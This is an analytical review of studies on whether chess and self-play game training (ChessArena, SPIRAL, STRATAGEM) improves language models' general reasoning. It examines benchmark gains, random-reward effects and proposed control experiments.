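| Chess fine-tuning, then mathematics reinforcement learning | 42.40 | 19.70 | 25.19 | 39.39 | 73.25 | 84.12 |
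| Mathematics reinforcement learning only | 28.00 | 21.30 | 25.19 | 42.37 | 77.47 | 85.53 |

The improvement on ZebraLogic is far too large to be luck. The test has 1,000 puzzles, so chance should move a score by only one or two points. The model's success rate rose from 70.3% to 92.2% on small puzzles, from 12.1% to 55.4% on medium ones, and from zero to 14.5% on large ones. It still solved almost none of the very largest.

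The other scores hardly changed. AIME 2025 rose by 0.69 points, which the researchers count as an improvement, but the competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about a fifth of a problem. The full chess training did not change the LiveCodeBench score and slightly lowered the scores on BigCodeBench, CruxEval and DROP.

They also report that programming improved when they added chess positions to reinforcement learning on other subjects. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 25.19 to 26.72 when chess was added to mathematics, and from 28.24 to 30.53 when it was added to mathematics and code. All the LiveCodeBench scores are whole multiples of 1/131, so the test probably had 131 problems. If so, the gains are two and three problems.

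### Chess or a way of answering

*ChessArena* attributes the gains outside chess mainly to reinforcement learning and treats them as evidence that chess reinforcement learning is effective. On ZebraLogic, chess fine-tuning alone added 4.5 points and mathematics reinforcement learning alone added 2.1. Together they added 16.5, three-quarters of the 22.1 points gained from the full chess training. Reinforcement learning therefore seems important, but most of the improvement occurs even when the reinforcement learning uses mathematics instead of chess.

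Reinforcement learning on chess produced a score 5.6 points higher than reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it used 56,000 positions compared with 10,000 mathematics problems, so the extra points may reflect more training. When the researchers kept the total at 10,000 and made a fifth of it chess, the ZebraLogic score was 39.0, lower than with mathematics alone. Adding chess to a mixture of mathematics and code made almost no difference (38.0 against 38.3).

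The high ZebraLogic scores have the chess fine-tuning in common. But the main examples in that fine-tuning teach both how to analyse a chess position and how a stronger language model lays out an analysis. They typically list what is on the board, propose several moves, compare them and then choose one. A model could apply this layout to a logic puzzle about houses and telephones without using anything it learned about chess.

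The sample answers suggest that this happened. On a puzzle with four houses, the untrained model went through the clues in one paragraph and gave an answer that violated some of them. The chess-trained model answered in six steps. When it found that neither remaining house could belong to the doctor, it went back to find the mistake, and it finally checked its solution against all ten clues. Its answers had also grown longer during reinforcement learning. On two harder puzzles, it kept placing people and revising their positions until it reached the length limit without giving a solution.

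The examples may have introduced a longer, more methodical way of answering, which reinforcement learning then taught the model to use well. Mathematics would also serve this purpose, since careful checking leads to more correct answers there too. This is a guess, but it would explain why the two stages together achieved much more than the sum of their separate effects. It is also more plausible than the idea that only the layout mattered. In that case fine-tuning alone should have been enough, but it raised the score by only 4.5 points.

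A control experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask the same stronger models for 21,000 analyses of something other than chess, such as planning a journey, with the same average length and filter for good final answers. They would fine-tune a second copy of Qwen3-8B on these and give both copies the same reinforcement learning in mathematics. If the second copy also scored about 42 on ZebraLogic, the chess content would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 28, chess would have contributed something that other careful analyses don't.

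It would also be useful to train another copy of the model on the original chess analyses, with each one paired with the wrong position. This would keep the style and chess vocabulary, but the analyses would no longer match the board. Each version should also have several training runs, since *ChessArena* reports only one score for each.

The variant trained only on mathematics, without the chess stage, had the best scores on AIME 2025, BigCodeBench, CruxEval and DROP. Someone who wanted a generally better model would probably have skipped chess, unless they particularly cared about puzzles involving houses.

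### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had language models improve by playing against themselves, without example answers from stronger models, so such examples can't explain the improvement. The models played noughts and crosses, a bargaining game about trading resources, and Kuhn poker, but not chess. Kuhn poker uses a deck of three cards. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet should fold and lose one chip, because calling can't win and would lose two.

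The same model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. Its instructions specify which side it is playing. At each turn, it writes out some reasoning followed by a move. A win scores 1, a loss −1, and a draw 0. Training then makes the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

Some positions are better than others from the start, so Liu and colleagues subtract an average, b, from each result R:

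A = R − b

The researchers keep a separate average score for each game and side, and subtract it from each result. If the player who moves first in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win from that side counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, because a win was already likely. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its average score on mathematics tests fell from about 35% to 12%. This suggests that the mathematics scores depend heavily on whether the model keeps writing out its steps.

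Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of each model on 25,000 games won by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Before | After copying winning games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
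| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play helped all five models and beat copying every time, but the gains varied widely. The three *base* models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points. The Llama model, which had already had such training, gained 2.0 points. The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason from the answers of a much stronger model, gained 1.4. These two smaller gains would be expected if self-play mainly gets a model to answer questions properly, because other training would already have provided most of that benefit. They are harder to explain if the games taught a new skill, since there is no obvious reason why it should help these two models so much less.

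The researchers' game results suggest the same thing. They played Qwen3-4B-Base against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games, three of which were used in training. It won 18.7% of the time on average before training and 59.5% after training on all three. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%. In noughts and crosses, the untrained base model did worse than random play (17.5% against 24.5%), so it probably lost many games by giving invalid answers, not just by choosing bad squares.

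Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 34.0 to 43.4, almost as much as training on all three games together. Kuhn poker has only twelve different situations in which a player has to make a decision, so it has very little relational structure for a model to map onto geometry or chemistry. The improvement must therefore come mostly from a habit, either one the model learned from the game or one it already had.

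### The patterns that appear in both places

Liu and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning habits come from the games. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model being trained worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics answers. It looked for regularities in 35% of games and 45% of mathematics answers. It calculated expected values, the average result of a choice over all its possible outcomes, in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers. Liu and colleagues interpret these pairs of figures as rates of transfer.

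The pairs show that the same patterns occur in the model's game and mathematics text, but not that it carried them from games to mathematics. Mathematicians have long split problems into cases, and the model could have learned to do so from the mathematics it read before it played any games. To show transfer, one would have to compare the patterns in its mathematics answers with the patterns in answers from a copy trained for as long on something else. It would also help to know whether the answers with these patterns were the ones that went from wrong to right after the game training.

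Experiments that changed the opponent give better evidence that the games themselves matter. Training against a player who moved at random didn't help and eventually made the model collapse. Training against a fixed language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, helped at first, but the improvement stopped once the model had found ways to exploit its opponent, which it was beating in 62.5% of games by the end. Self-play kept the games close to even throughout and led to better results on the reasoning tests. So the quality of the opponent matters, and it isn't enough for a model to write many answers while playing a game. These results don't show that the model benefits from learning strategy, however, because a close contest also gives a steadier signal about which answers are better, and that could help draw out abilities the model already had.

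### Scoring the reasoning as well as the result

Winning doesn't require the kind of reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. A poker player who always folds a jack will do well without ever comparing two outcomes. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore changed the self-play method so that the reward also depends on how the model reasons. GPT-4 reads the games and gives two scores, and the researchers replace A with

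A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. A remark that a bet usually means a strong card would score near 0, and a list of cases with the expected value of each would score near 1. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning becomes deeper, adapts to the opponent and stays consistent from turn to turn.

Suppose a win has A = 0.6. If the model reasoned only in terms of the game and ψ is 0, then A′ is 0 and the win has no effect on training. If the reasoning was general and also developed well, A′ is 0.8. The same formula applies to losses, so losing doesn't discourage the model from game-specific reasoning.

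Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and report improvements in mathematics, science and programming. In mathematics competitions, the model's score rose from 10% to 20% on AIME 2024, from 3.3% to 13.3% on AIME 2025, and from 50% to 60% on AMC 2023. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it gained about 10 points and reached 77.9%. The mathematics gains look more dramatic as percentages than they are, because the tests are small. The model solved three more of the 30 problems on each AIME and four more of the 40 in the AMC set.

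They also ran the original SPIRAL method again under their own conditions. The trained model scored 45% on AMC 2023, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop is only two problems, so it is weak evidence of a failed replication. Liu and colleagues also averaged 32 attempts at each problem, while the new scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests a single attempt. On Minerva, a larger set of mathematics questions, the two groups' results for the trained model almost agree (42.3% and 42.6%). On the 500 problems of MATH500, the rerun scored 71% and the original 78.2%, a gap that chance doesn't easily explain. The gain from self-play therefore seems real on some tests but sensitive to the details of training and testing.

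The changed reward also makes it harder to tell what the games contribute. GPT-4 now directly rewards text that is abstract, well structured and consistent, roughly like a good answer to a mathematics problem. Feng and colleagues checked that Claude and Gemini largely agree with GPT-4's scores, and that people also find the resulting reasoning more general. So the scores measure something recognisable, but a model could learn to write this way from any subject. When the researchers removed ψ and kept the rest, the AIME 2024 score fell by two problems and the AMC score by three. A more informative experiment would keep both of GPT-4's scores and decide the winner of each game by tossing a coin.

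### Improvement from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an older Qwen model for mathematics, on math problems and rewarded it at random, regardless of its answers. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers, so most of the improvement required no information about which answers were right. Random rewards generally failed with Llama and with OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

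Shao and colleagues attributed part of the effect to this Qwen model's tendency to write a small computer program as part of its solution. Nothing runs the program, but solutions that include one are more often correct. The training method tends to strengthen whatever a model already does frequently, even if the rewards are random, and the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to more than 90%. Mingqi Wu and colleagues later offered another explanation, that the older Qwen models had seen many of the test problems during their original training and the random rewards helped bring out the memorised answers.

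These findings don't show that the gains from games are spurious. They concern a different generation of Qwen models, and Octothinker, which comes from the Llama family, gained 8 points from self-play. However, Octothinker's developers had given it extra training on mathematics to make it respond better to reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary Llama model, gained only 2 points.

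Liu and colleagues discuss the problem and note that playing against random opponents also gives partly random rewards, yet didn't help. That is some evidence, but a model still wins more often against a random opponent when it plays better. In a true random-reward control, the model would play itself in the same games, with the same instructions and the same amount of text, but the reward for each game would be independent of its result. The difference between that model and the ordinary one would be the effect of learning to win.

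Some of the improvement on mathematics tests may also come from learning the answer format. These tests usually require the final answer in a special box so that a program can find it, and a base model that solves the problem but omits the box gets no credit. The models in Liu and colleagues' games put their moves in the same kind of box, so they practised the format thousands of times. Researchers could measure this effect by having people mark a sample of answers from before and after the game training without regard to format.

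Even the starting score depends on such details. Both groups tested Qwen3-4B-Base on Minerva before any game training. Liu and colleagues measured 29.4%, while the figures in *STRATAGEM* imply about 24.3%. This five-point difference is half the average gain reported for self-play.

### Questions about the world

Some of the tests do include questions about the world, and their results are perhaps the clearest case of elicitation. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, Octothinker's score rose from 30.8% to 49.3% after self-play. The rules of the three games contain no biology, so any biological facts the model used must have come from its earlier training. The games can only have helped it find those facts, reason from them or present its answers in the right way.

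A higher score on ZebraLogic is also limited evidence that a model will reason better about real events. A ZebraLogic puzzle has exact rules and complete information, like a chess position. So do most mathematics and programming problems, and checking every case methodically is a good way to solve all of them. A question about a real event usually leaves out something important. Someone who wants to know whether a bridge will open on time can list the possible delays and examine each one, but has to look beyond the question to find out which are likely.

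None of these three studies asked a model to predict real events. A suitable test would use questions whose answers became known only after all the training was finished, such as whether a particular bill would pass or a factory would open that year. Researchers would ask the model these questions before and after chess training, with the same background documents each time. They would also need a third version, trained for equally long on another subject, to control for gains from learning to answer more carefully. Among the existing tests, DROP comes closest to requiring reasoning from a description of real events, because its passages include accounts of wars and football matches. The chess-trained Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 points lower on DROP than the model it started from.
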